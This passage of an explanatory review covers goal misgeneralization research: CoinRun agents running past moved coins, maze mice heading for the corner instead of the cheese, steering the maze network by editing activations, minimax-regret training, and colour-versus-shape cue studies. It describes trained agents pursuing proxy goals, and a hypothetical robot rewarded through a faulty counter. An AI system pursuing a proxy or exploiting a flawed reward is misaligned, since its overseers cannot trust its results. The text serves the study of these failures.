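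Hilton and colleagues also proposed a *diversity hypothesis*: interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at that level. When they trained on just 100 game levels, the features they found responded to irrelevant background objects, and the critic seemed to have memorised how long each game level takes. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven", partly because two of the researchers scored the features by eye. But it fits the coin result, because the positions of enemies and boxes varied between game levels while the coin's position relative to the wall did not. By the same reasoning, an agent would need to train with coins in many settings to develop a feature that recognises a coin in any setting.

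### Random coins in a few training levels

The most direct fix is to train with coins in other places. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of training levels, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization, in which it reached the end of the level without the coin.

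Goal misgeneralization became rarer as the share of levels with randomly placed coins rose, and most of the improvement came from the first small increases. One reader estimated from the published graph that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to cut misgeneralization to about a third.

The 2% also overstates how much evidence the agent had, because many of those levels don't separate the two goals. In Armstrong's levels, the script that only moves right got the coin 55.5% of the time. If the same holds in training, fewer than half of the levels with a random coin are distinguishing episodes, and so less than 1% of all training levels are. This is close to p = 0.01 in the example with the bucket and the streetlight, and training with such rare episodes was evidently effective, at least in part.

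Even a small share amounts to many episodes over a long training run. A level lasts at most 1,000 time steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 attempts. At least 4,000 of them would have had a randomly placed coin, and probably well over a thousand would have been distinguishing episodes.

CoinRun is also easier to correct because the agent often hits the coin by accident. When the coin is placed at random, an agent that runs right through the level often bumps into it and gets its 10 points in the middle of the level, with no wall nearby. This is direct evidence that touching the coin earns the reward. The robot that always throws at the streetlight never hits the bucket in the dark, so it gets no such evidence there. A game in which the agent never touched the coin by chance might need many more altered levels.

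Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved rather than how often. When they placed it at random within the rightmost 20% of every training level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. In one respect this result is stronger than Koch's, because Koch's agents had trained with some coins in all parts of a level, while these agents had never seen a coin in the first four fifths. They must have learned something about the coin itself, since heading for a somewhat larger area at the right end would not have led them to coins elsewhere.

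Neither experiment removed the problem completely when few coins were placed randomly. With random coins in 2% of levels, Koch's agents still ran past the coin about a third as often as before. The agents trained with more random coins also died or got stuck more often. Perhaps going after coins leads an agent into more dangerous places, or perhaps a more complicated task takes longer to learn, but the experiment doesn't show which.

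A more basic limitation is that someone has to know what to vary. Random positions teach the agent that position doesn't matter, but every coin in training still looks the same. An agent that had learned to pursue small yellow things would pass all of these tests. Similarly, the strawberry robot learned to find its bucket in any light but still mistook a man's nose for a strawberry. Regret-based training, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests on mazes, is meant to make an agent practise more on the rare levels where it does badly, but those levels still have to be available in training.

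### Learning two rewards and choosing between them

Other researchers have looked for fixes that don't need rewards from levels where the coin has been moved. Because the training levels fit more than one reward function, Armstrong and colleagues use a method that learns two. Both explain the rewards in training but disagree about new situations.

The method needs images from new situations to find such a disagreement. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards in these levels. The method compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.

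The researchers tried two ways of using the two reward hypotheses. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two rewards, so it tried to do both. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picked the hypothesis whose image showed the intended goal. This agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

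| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The last agent's behaviour also shows that the improvement is real. In one level, it turns back for a coin it has passed, while the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall. In another, it jumps straight to a coin surrounded by monsters, which is safe because touching the coin ends the level.

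The paper's full title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the reported scores don't show how often it died and how often it ran past the coin. The comparison is also a little uneven, because this agent had 100,000 extra steps of practice in levels with moved coins and the standard agent had none, although that is very little next to the original 200 million steps.

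The step that produces the hypotheses is harder to assess, because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how it finds two reward functions that differ in a useful way. Some published methods have the same general aim. One trains a single classifier with several outputs and penalises the outputs for agreeing on unlabelled images. But a pair of images can differ in many ways, and here the two hypotheses happened to be the two that mattered. With a less familiar task, the person choosing might see two wrong options, or two images that both look right.

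### Feedback from a language model

A language model might notice the ambiguity without help. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this in a maze game from the same collection as CoinRun, in which a mouse has to find cheese. During training, the cheese is always somewhere in a region at the upper right corner.

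The researchers paused training after two thirds of its 75 million time steps. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task, with sample runs written out as text, and asked how the training might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location always went together. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, showed GPT-4 pairs of those runs, and asked which run in each pair it preferred. They formed about 1,800 pairs from 158 runs.

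Developers also use the next step to train chatbots from human preferences. A second network, the *reward model*, gives each run a total score and is trained to score the preferred run higher. If the totals are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first run is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). The agent then finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the game's own reward.

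Nait El Barj and Sautory repeated this for ten sizes of the region that could contain the cheese. At seven of the ten sizes, the agent did better than one trained only on the game's reward, with the largest gain at size 4. It did no better at size 1, where the cheese was always in exactly the same corner.

This last result limits what the method could do for CoinRun. The reward model had learned to penalise an agent for running to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. But if the cheese is always in the corner in the mazes where the agent completes its training, that penalty never applies, however good the reward model is. Ordinary CoinRun has the same problem, because the coin is always at the end of the level. The agent would need further practice in levels with moved coins, and the language model would then be useful mainly for suggesting those levels and scoring the agent's play in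 them when the game's own reward isn't available.

GPT-4 helped even though it solved only 10% of the mazes it tried itself. It judged correctly whether a run reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples, where guessing would give about 50%. It also chose the run shown second in 56% of pairs, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. Newer models would presumably judge the runs more accurately, but that wouldn't change the result when the cheese never moves.

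### Asking for help when something looks wrong

An agent could also keep its faulty policy and hand over control when the situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun. They trained a "weak" agent on ordinary levels and an "expert" on levels with moved coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and the expert chose the next action whenever the weak agent requested help.

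The agent's uncertainty seemed a natural signal for when to ask for help. PPO gives each possible action a probability, and an uncertain agent might spread its probabilities widely. Trinh and colleagues tested five measures of uncertainty. They set the thresholds from training, so that the agent would ask, for example, when its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of ordinary situations. With each measure, the agent got more coins than it did without help, even when it asked rarely, and the five measures did not differ significantly.

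But the agent asked for help at the wrong time. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, which was the only thing that had changed. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. We would expect this from a policy that moves right, because a coin in an odd place doesn't make it uncertain. It becomes uncertain only when it can't go any further and the level doesn't end.

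The researchers next used a separate anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary observations look like and flags those that differ greatly. On the raw image, the detector did barely better than the uncertainty measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better on the last hidden layer of the agent's network, just before the output. But its requests for help showed no connection with the appearance of the coin, and asking at random times worked about as well. Asking at random times also clearly beat all five uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because it brings in the expert early, before the agent has passed the coin.

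To see how much better an asking strategy could be, the researchers trained two with full access to the moved-coin levels. One received the game's image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other used only the weak agent's last hidden layer and asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both strategies collected far more coins than random asking and outperformed the expert playing alone.

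Trinh and colleagues take the second strategy as a sign that the weak agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That conclusion may be too strong, because they looked at the last hidden layer, whereas Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in a middle layer of a different network. Both findings could be correct if the early layers detect coins and the later ones discard that information because the choice of action doesn't depend on it. The last layer may also contain a faint trace of the coin, with ledges just being easier to use. Training a small classifier to locate the coin from each layer would be a more direct test.

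In either case, training a network only to choose good actions gives it little reason to track things that never affected the choice. An agent that must decide when to ask for help is therefore unlikely to find good warnings about those things in its internal state. Assuming access to an expert is also generous, because the expert was trained on levels with the coin in random places, and anyone who could produce such levels with a correct reward could have trained the first agent on them. The experiment makes more sense if the expert stands for a person who knows the goal and whose time is expensive, but the scores included no penalty for asking.

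*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, adds a penalty for using the expert. The agent can both hand over control and take it back, and it loses a fixed fraction α of the expert's average reward per step whenever it uses the expert. At α = 1, an agent that always uses the expert ends up with about zero reward.

The agent must learn when to ask without meeting the expert or the new situations in advance. Danesh and colleagues therefore chose between strategies by simulating the problem in the training levels, with a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, which included grid worlds, simulated robot tasks and games from the collection that contains CoinRun. No method was consistently the best, and all fell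 well short of a strategy trained with access to the test conditions. This procedure seemed to pick out good strategies well enough, so they attributed most of the shortfall to the strategies being too simple.

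## The cheese in the corner: when a place replaces the object

The CoinRun agent learned to follow a direction instead of seeking an object. Langosco and colleagues found a related mistake in the maze game with the mouse and the cheese, where the agent learned to go to a place. In the original game, the cheese is at a random spot in each maze, but the researchers changed the training mazes so that it was always in the upper right corner. The walls still differed from maze to maze, so the mouse had to learn to find its way there.

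They then placed the cheese at random spots. The mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner. It had no trouble with the unfamiliar walls, so this was goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure.

If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent has no reason to notice it. To make location a less reliable guide, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a square region at the upper right. They trained separate agents with regions from 1 to 16 squares wide. The largest mazes are 25 by 25 squares, so a region 5 squares wide covers 4% of one, and a region 16 squares wide covers 41%.

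As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. With a region 5 squares wide, a mouse that went to the corner square and stayed there would miss the cheese whenever the cheese was off its route, so it had to learn to look for the cheese to get it reliably.

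Heading for the corner still works for most of the journey, because the mouse starts at the lower left and its routes to the corner and to the cheese usually coincide for much of the way. Overshooting the cheese also lowers the reward only slightly. The reward of 10 is multiplied by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a ten-step detour lowers it by about 0.1. These are plausible reasons for the mouse's habit of heading to the corner, but the experiment didn't test them.

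### One network, two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines when one of these trained agents, the one with the region 5 squares wide, goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million adjustable numbers, and it receives a picture of the whole maze at every step.

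The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the mouse's routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same until they split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region.

The mouse got the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. Little of that can be luck, because a mouse walking straight to the corner would never pass the cheese in these mazes. The agents with regions 1 or 2 squares wide favored the corner much more strongly and did not go after cheese outside the upper right 5 by 5 squares. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the 5-square agent, reports that the mouse gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze, though very rarely.

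Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the mouse's choice from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and from the distance between the decision square and the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the distances into a probability, and predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was less likely to choose the cheese as each distance grew.

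Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other distances lowered it by less than a percentage point. The number of steps to the cheese still seems to matter, because in one pair of mazes a longer path made the mouse far less likely to pursue the cheese, even though the straight-line distances from the decision square stayed the same.

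The evidence that the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's behavior is weaker. An effect would be surprising, since the mouse can't walk through walls, but Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. When they repeated the analysis on 13 agents trained with different regions, this distance had no weight in three of them and the opposite effect in one.

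A mouse trained in this way could easily have learned to head for the upper right corner and turn off towards any cheese nearby. In the training mazes, the cheese was always near the corner, and it was probably only a few steps away when the routes to the two split. So the mouse never practised choosing between the corner and cheese on the other side of the maze.

### Redirecting the mouse

To see how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through it. For each picture, this layer produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each grid is a *channel*, and each of the 32,768 numbers is an *activation*. In 11 of the channels, high activations appeared where the cheese was and moved when it moved. The researchers picked these channels by eye, so they needed to check whether the network used them.

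They ran the agent in one maze while replacing the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels encode only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same spot in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same spot, and in 40% when it was in different spots. The channels therefore mostly encode the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information that affects the agent's moves.

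A broader check gave a less clear result. Over all the open squares of 30 mazes, swapping the channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26% with cheese at a random spot and 0.88% with cheese at the same spot. For 11 channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between 1.26% and 0.88% is smaller than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. However, most squares require no choice between cheese and corner, so the average may hide larger changes at the few that do.

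Next, they tried to steer the mouse. They chose a spot in the maze, found the matching activation in one of the 11 channels, and set it to 5.5. Changing this one number out of 32,768 often made the mouse walk to the chosen part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well the further the spot was from the route to the upper right corner.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the mouse would take each correct step towards a target. They took the geometric mean over the path so that they could compare long and short paths. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even with a 0.7 chance of getting each step right, a mouse has only about a 3% chance of walking ten steps without a mistake. Putting real cheese on the target worked better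 than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

It is debatable whether the 11 channels represent a goal or just a location. Mini and colleagues use the term "goal representations", but the edit may work like drawing a false piece of cheese on the mouse's map, which would change the mouse's beliefs without changing its goal.

Another of their experiments fits that reading. They recorded the whole layer's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activations while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make the mouse more drawn to cheese. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese lay within about two squares of the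 original spot, whereas a general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is.

The researchers found a similar way to strengthen the pull of the corner. They altered a maze to open a path to its top right square, and recorded how the activations differed from those in the original maze. Adding this difference drew the mouse towards the corner, though subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Turner, who supervised the project, reports that subtracting the cheese difference while adding the corner difference makes the mouse ignore the cheese and also draws it more strongly to the corner.

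Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The edits partly support this, because the network still tends to go to the corner when the cheese is hidden from it, and this habit can be strengthened separately. The edits show less about where the habit comes from, because nobody identified channels for the corner like those for the cheese. The behaviour could also be described as a single rule, such as "go to the upper right, but detour to cheese that is close enough".

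The mouse can recognise cheese outside the training region and usually walks to it, so "the agent learned the wrong goal" is too simple a description. It would probably pass a test that only used cheese fairly near the corner. A repair might only need to make the mouse use its existing ability in more of the maze, without teaching it anything new about cheese.

### Levels that tell the cheese from the corner

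Editing a network after training requires someone to notice the problem first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead examines which training objectives allow an agent to learn the corner as its goal.

The theory is about *levels*. A level is one layout of the game, such as a maze with its walls, its cheese and the mouse's starting point. The *return* is the total reward from an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less.

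A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount, C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Mazes where walls completely surround the cheese are an exception, because every policy earns 0 and training on them can't teach the agent to prefer the cheese.

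These labels depend on the proxy goal one has in mind. When the training region is 5 squares wide, many training mazes distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner square", but none distinguish it from "go to the upper right region and take any cheese there". That may be why the agents kept relying on location even though the cheese was usually not in the corner square.

The share of distinguishing levels is α (alpha) in training and β (beta) in deployment, when people use the trained agent. The theory requires only that β is larger than α, but the worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The mouse then rarely has to choose between cheese and corner during training, but almost always does in deployment.

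### Two theorems and one mouse

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average return over the training levels, but in practice the result falls short of the maximum. The theory represents this shortfall with a tolerance ε (epsilon), and assumes that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the maximum.

Suppose that reaching the cheese is worth 1, however long it takes, and missing it is worth 0. Distinguishing levels make up 2% of training and 90% of deployment, so α = 0.02 and β = 0.9. Let ε = 0.03 and C = 0.9. One mouse always reaches the cheese, and the other always goes to the corner.

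| Where the mouse goes | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Largest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To the corner | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1 |

By Theorem 1, if α is at most ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible return there by more than β × C. The corner mouse in the example is such a policy. It loses 0.02 in training, which is less than the tolerance of 0.03, and 0.9 in deployment, which is more than β × C = 0.81.

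The proof builds a policy like this for any game that meets the conditions. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy does what is best for the proxy goal, which is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than C. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it can lose at most 1 in any level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than β × C.

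The theorem shows that such a policy is acceptable under ordinary training, but not that training will find it. In the example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese is also acceptable, and inductive bias may favour either policy. Engineers can't look up ε like a setting, because it stands for how far a particular training run ends up from the best possible result, and that distance is usually unknown.

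Theorem 2 concerns a different objective, *minimax regret*. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. The objective is to find the policy with the smallest average regret against an opponent who picks, for each policy, the mixture of levels that makes its average regret as large as possible. By Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case average regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever α and β are.

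The proof starts with an ideal mouse that acts optimally in every level. Its regret is 0 everywhere, so the smallest possible regret against the opponent is also 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε against any mixture the opponent could pick. The deployment mixture is one of these, so the policy's average regret there is also at most ε. In the example, any acceptable mouse must average at least 0.97 in deployment. The corner mouse is not acceptable, because the opponent would give it only mazes with moved cheese, where its regret is 1.

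The same tolerance is far harder to achieve in Theorem 2, where it applies to worst-case regret. A policy that misses the cheese in one maze out of a million loses almost nothing on average, but its worst-case regret is 1. A real training run might therefore get within 0.03 of the best average return while its worst-case regret stays far above 0.03. Theorem 2 guarantees a good result only if training can meet this much stricter requirement.

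An opponent that picks the levels with the lowest return can pick mazes in which walls surround the cheese. Every mouse gets a return of 0 there, so the agent learns nothing. When the researchers tried this objective, usually about 80% of the mazes their procedure kept for practice were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Using regret instead avoids this problem because an unsolvable maze has a regret of 0.

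### Regret-based training in practice

No computer can check every possible mixture of levels, so the researchers tested methods that approximate the opponent. They built three games on a grid 13 squares wide. In the first, the cheese is usually in a corner, this time the upper left. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse is rewarded only for opening chests with keys, but it may learn to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

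The standard method, *domain randomization*, draws levels at random from the training mixture. The researchers compared it with two methods that favour levels with high regret:

- *Robust prioritized level replay* draws levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the 4,096 levels where it is highest. The agent learns only from these.
- *ACCEL* does the same, but also makes random changes to the levels the agent has practised on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these changes could copy and vary distinguishing levels but could not create one from an ordinary level.

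Both methods require a value for the best possible return in each level. The researchers either calculated it exactly, which is feasible in such small games, or used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal in the corner and key games until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

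Domain randomization needed 10% in the corner game, while 2% had already markedly improved results in CoinRun. Part of the difference may be that the CoinRun agent hit coins by accident, whereas a mouse heading for a corner will seldom come across moved cheese. But the two games and their networks also differ in other ways.

Regret-based training took about twice as long on the same hardware, because the agent has to play extra episodes to estimate its regret. Training longer with domain randomization was not a good substitute. In the dish game, training past the usual 200 million steps gradually fixed the problem at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The benefit from longer training is consistent with Theorem 1, since longer training should lower ε.

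The regret-based methods also failed in several cases. When distinguishing levels were very rare, the methods seldom or never drew one, and they can't replay a level they have never drawn. At α = 0, all the main methods failed. ACCEL succeeded there only after the researchers let it make changes that turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, such as moving the cheese to a random spot. So the training mixture doesn't need to contain distinguishing levels if something else can produce them.

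In the key game, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the agent's own best result to estimate regret. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels of this game, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance. Its best result is then too low, the estimated regret is too small, and ACCEL concentrates on the wrong levels. ACCEL also did worse than the simpler replay method, apparently because multiplying levels made the error more harmful.

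The researchers placed the cheese at 122 positions in the same maze and found that some agents that did well on average still reliably missed it at particular positions. They also moved the cheese only within a small region around the corner, as Langosco and colleagues had done, but in just a small share of the training levels. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly with every size of region when tested with cheese anywhere in the maze. The regret-based methods found the rare levels with moved cheese, and in some cases this was enough to make the agent look for cheese everywhere.

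### What the strawberry field would need

In the strawberry field, a level is one combination of daylight, lamps, plants and bucket position. For the robot that throws at the brightest object, regret is 0 by day and 0.9 on an evening with the streetlight on. Ordinary training could accept this robot if such evenings are rare enough. Minimax regret with a tolerance of, say, 0.01 would reject it however rare they are, because the opponent would choose only such evenings.

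*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states two assumptions that this depends on. The first is that training can include distinguishing levels. Nobody has to know in advance which levels these are, or what the proxy goal is, but the method must be able to produce those levels, probably in a simulator. If the engineers build a simulator with a movable sun and no streetlights, the opponent can't choose an evening with a lamp. Theorem 2's guarantee then covers every kind of daylight but not the streetlight. It also doesn't cover the man with the red nose unless the simulator includes people.

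Including evenings in the simulator may still not be enough. Suppose the method estimates regret as the gap between the robot's best result so far and its current result. If the robot has thrown every strawberry at the lamp, both results are 0 on those evenings. The estimated regret is then 0, so the method discards the evenings as useless for training. This is a more extreme version of the failure in the key game. The engineers could avoid it by adding some randomness to the robot's throws, or by setting the achievable return to 0.9 for any level with ripe fruit and a bucket within reach.

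Theorem 2 also assumes that the policy has full information about the level. Suppose that in thick fog the bucket is behind one of two crates, and the robot has one throw and can't tell which crate it is. Its best option is to choose at random, which gives an average regret of 0.5. No training can reduce the worst case below 0.5, so a robot that also had a regret of 0.5 on clear evenings would still satisfy the objective. The paper proves a weaker guarantee that allows for this gap in such cases, and points to a refined objective that could close it.

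The second assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is a strong requirement, because those levels are unusual and engineers have probably checked the reward mostly in ordinary ones. If a camera counts the strawberries in the bucket, it may miss some at dusk, and then the robot gets too little reward for doing the right thing in the levels meant to correct it.

A camera that counts any red lump would be worse. If the robot once drops a red nose in the bucket and gets credit for it, the best result for that level is now higher than the robot normally achieves by picking strawberries. The estimated regret goes up, so the robot practises that level more often. Regret-based training is good at finding rare levels where the robot could earn more reward, and it would find levels with a counting error just as readily.

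## The yellow line and the gem: which of two cues wins

In the corner maze, the agent could learn to go to the cheese or to a particular place. Langosco and colleagues also built a version in which location doesn't help. The mouse earns its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which is in a different spot in each maze. An agent can succeed by following either the line's colour or its shape, since each identifies it perfectly. To find out which the agent had learned, the researchers put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, but no yellow line.

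The agent went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 runs, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between about 83% and 95%, so luck can't explain the result.

It is less clear here than in the moved-coin test that the agent did anything wrong. A reward of 10 for reaching something yellow and a reward of 10 for reaching a diagonal line would have produced exactly the same rewards in training. In the moved-coin test, the coin was still in the level, and the reward function still assigned it a value. Here, the yellow line is missing, and it was the only object that ever earned a reward. Taken literally, the training reward is 0 for both the gem and the red line.

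Langosco and colleagues therefore call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. If the designers wanted yellow things, the same run is a success. Their formal definition requires a low reward in the test, so someone has to decide what the test reward is before the definition can apply. The experiment itself measures the inductive bias of this network and training method.

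### What a yellow line looks like to the agent

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result and found a problem with the images the agent sees. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When an object remained visible, it was one to four coloured pixels. If the agent can't see the red line, its going to the gem is little evidence that it prefers colour to shape. The line and the gem also differed slightly in their shade of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

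Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these flaws. Their mazes are always 5 by 5 squares and have no dead ends, the objects have pure colours, and touching either object ends the episode. Training one agent takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained on the yellow line again favoured the yellow gem over the red line, so although the vanishing lines had weakened the original evidence, they weren't the whole cause of this preference.

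The researchers then trained 100 agents the same way, changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines a network's starting values and, in this experiment, which levels it trains on. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. An agent walking to a yellow line accidentally steps on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

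Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, while several had no preference but still reached an object quickly. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line, though others still went to the gem. An agent that only follows yellow should treat a green line the same as a red one.

The likely explanation is in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a yellow line appears in two of the three grids, or *channels*:

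| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | bright | bright | dark |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright | dark |
| Red line | bright | dark | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright | dark |

An agent can find every yellow line using the green channel alone. An agent that does this can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. A green line and a yellow gem look equally bright to it, so it can tell them apart only by shape, and it can go to the line. An agent that relies on the red channel would do the opposite. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour or shape comes mainly from an arbitrary choice of channel.

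The game's background textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which might have made one channel more useful than another. To test this, they replaced the textures with black and trained 100 new agents. Against black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. When agents chose between the two lines, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, a relationship that explained 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

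The colour channel can't explain all of the agents' choices. One agent chose the green line over the red line, and the red line over the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned the shape as well as a colour. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a pure red line against black, where only the red channel shows the goal. A yellow line and a red gem are equally bright in that channel, so an agent using it should choose by shape. But the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

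### How much depends on the seed

The experiments show *underspecification*, which means that several different policies fit the training data and reward equally well. All of these agents could learn the training task, but changing only the seed changed what some of them did when given a green line and a yellow gem. Measurement error is too small to explain these differences, because the standard error of an agent's score over 1,000 test levels is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

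Langosco and colleagues reported that their results held over several seeds, and the results from the 100 agents mostly match theirs for the gem and the red line. A preference can therefore look stable in one test and depend on chance in another that seems almost identical.

Rare seeds can produce stranger behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. A strong preference over 1,000 levels isn't noise, although a search of that many agents will turn up some oddities, and the researchers dismiss one they found as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Someone who trained five agents would probably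 never see a behaviour that occurs once in 500.

Studies of image classifiers disagree about how much seeds matter. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks generally matched objects by shape rather than colour, but how strongly they did so varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed, and also fluctuated during a single training run. The networks still classified photographs almost equally well.

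In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) found much less variation. They trained classifiers on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all gave the right answer, then tested them on drawings in which these cues disagreed. Three kinds of network relied almost completely on colour, and ten runs of each gave similar results.

These findings may be compatible if the random seed matters most when two cues are about equally easy to learn. On a black background, little favours the red channel over the green one, so chance can determine which one the agent uses. In the drawings of Scimeca and colleagues, colour may have been so much easier to learn than shape that no ordinary seed could make the network favour shape. This is a guess, since neither study varied how similar the cues were in difficulty.

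### Twelve objects and two rounds of training

A single pair of objects can't show whether agents generally favour colour or shape. Brown and Young (2026) tested hundreds of pairs in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* and also asked how an agent's earlier training affects its choice.

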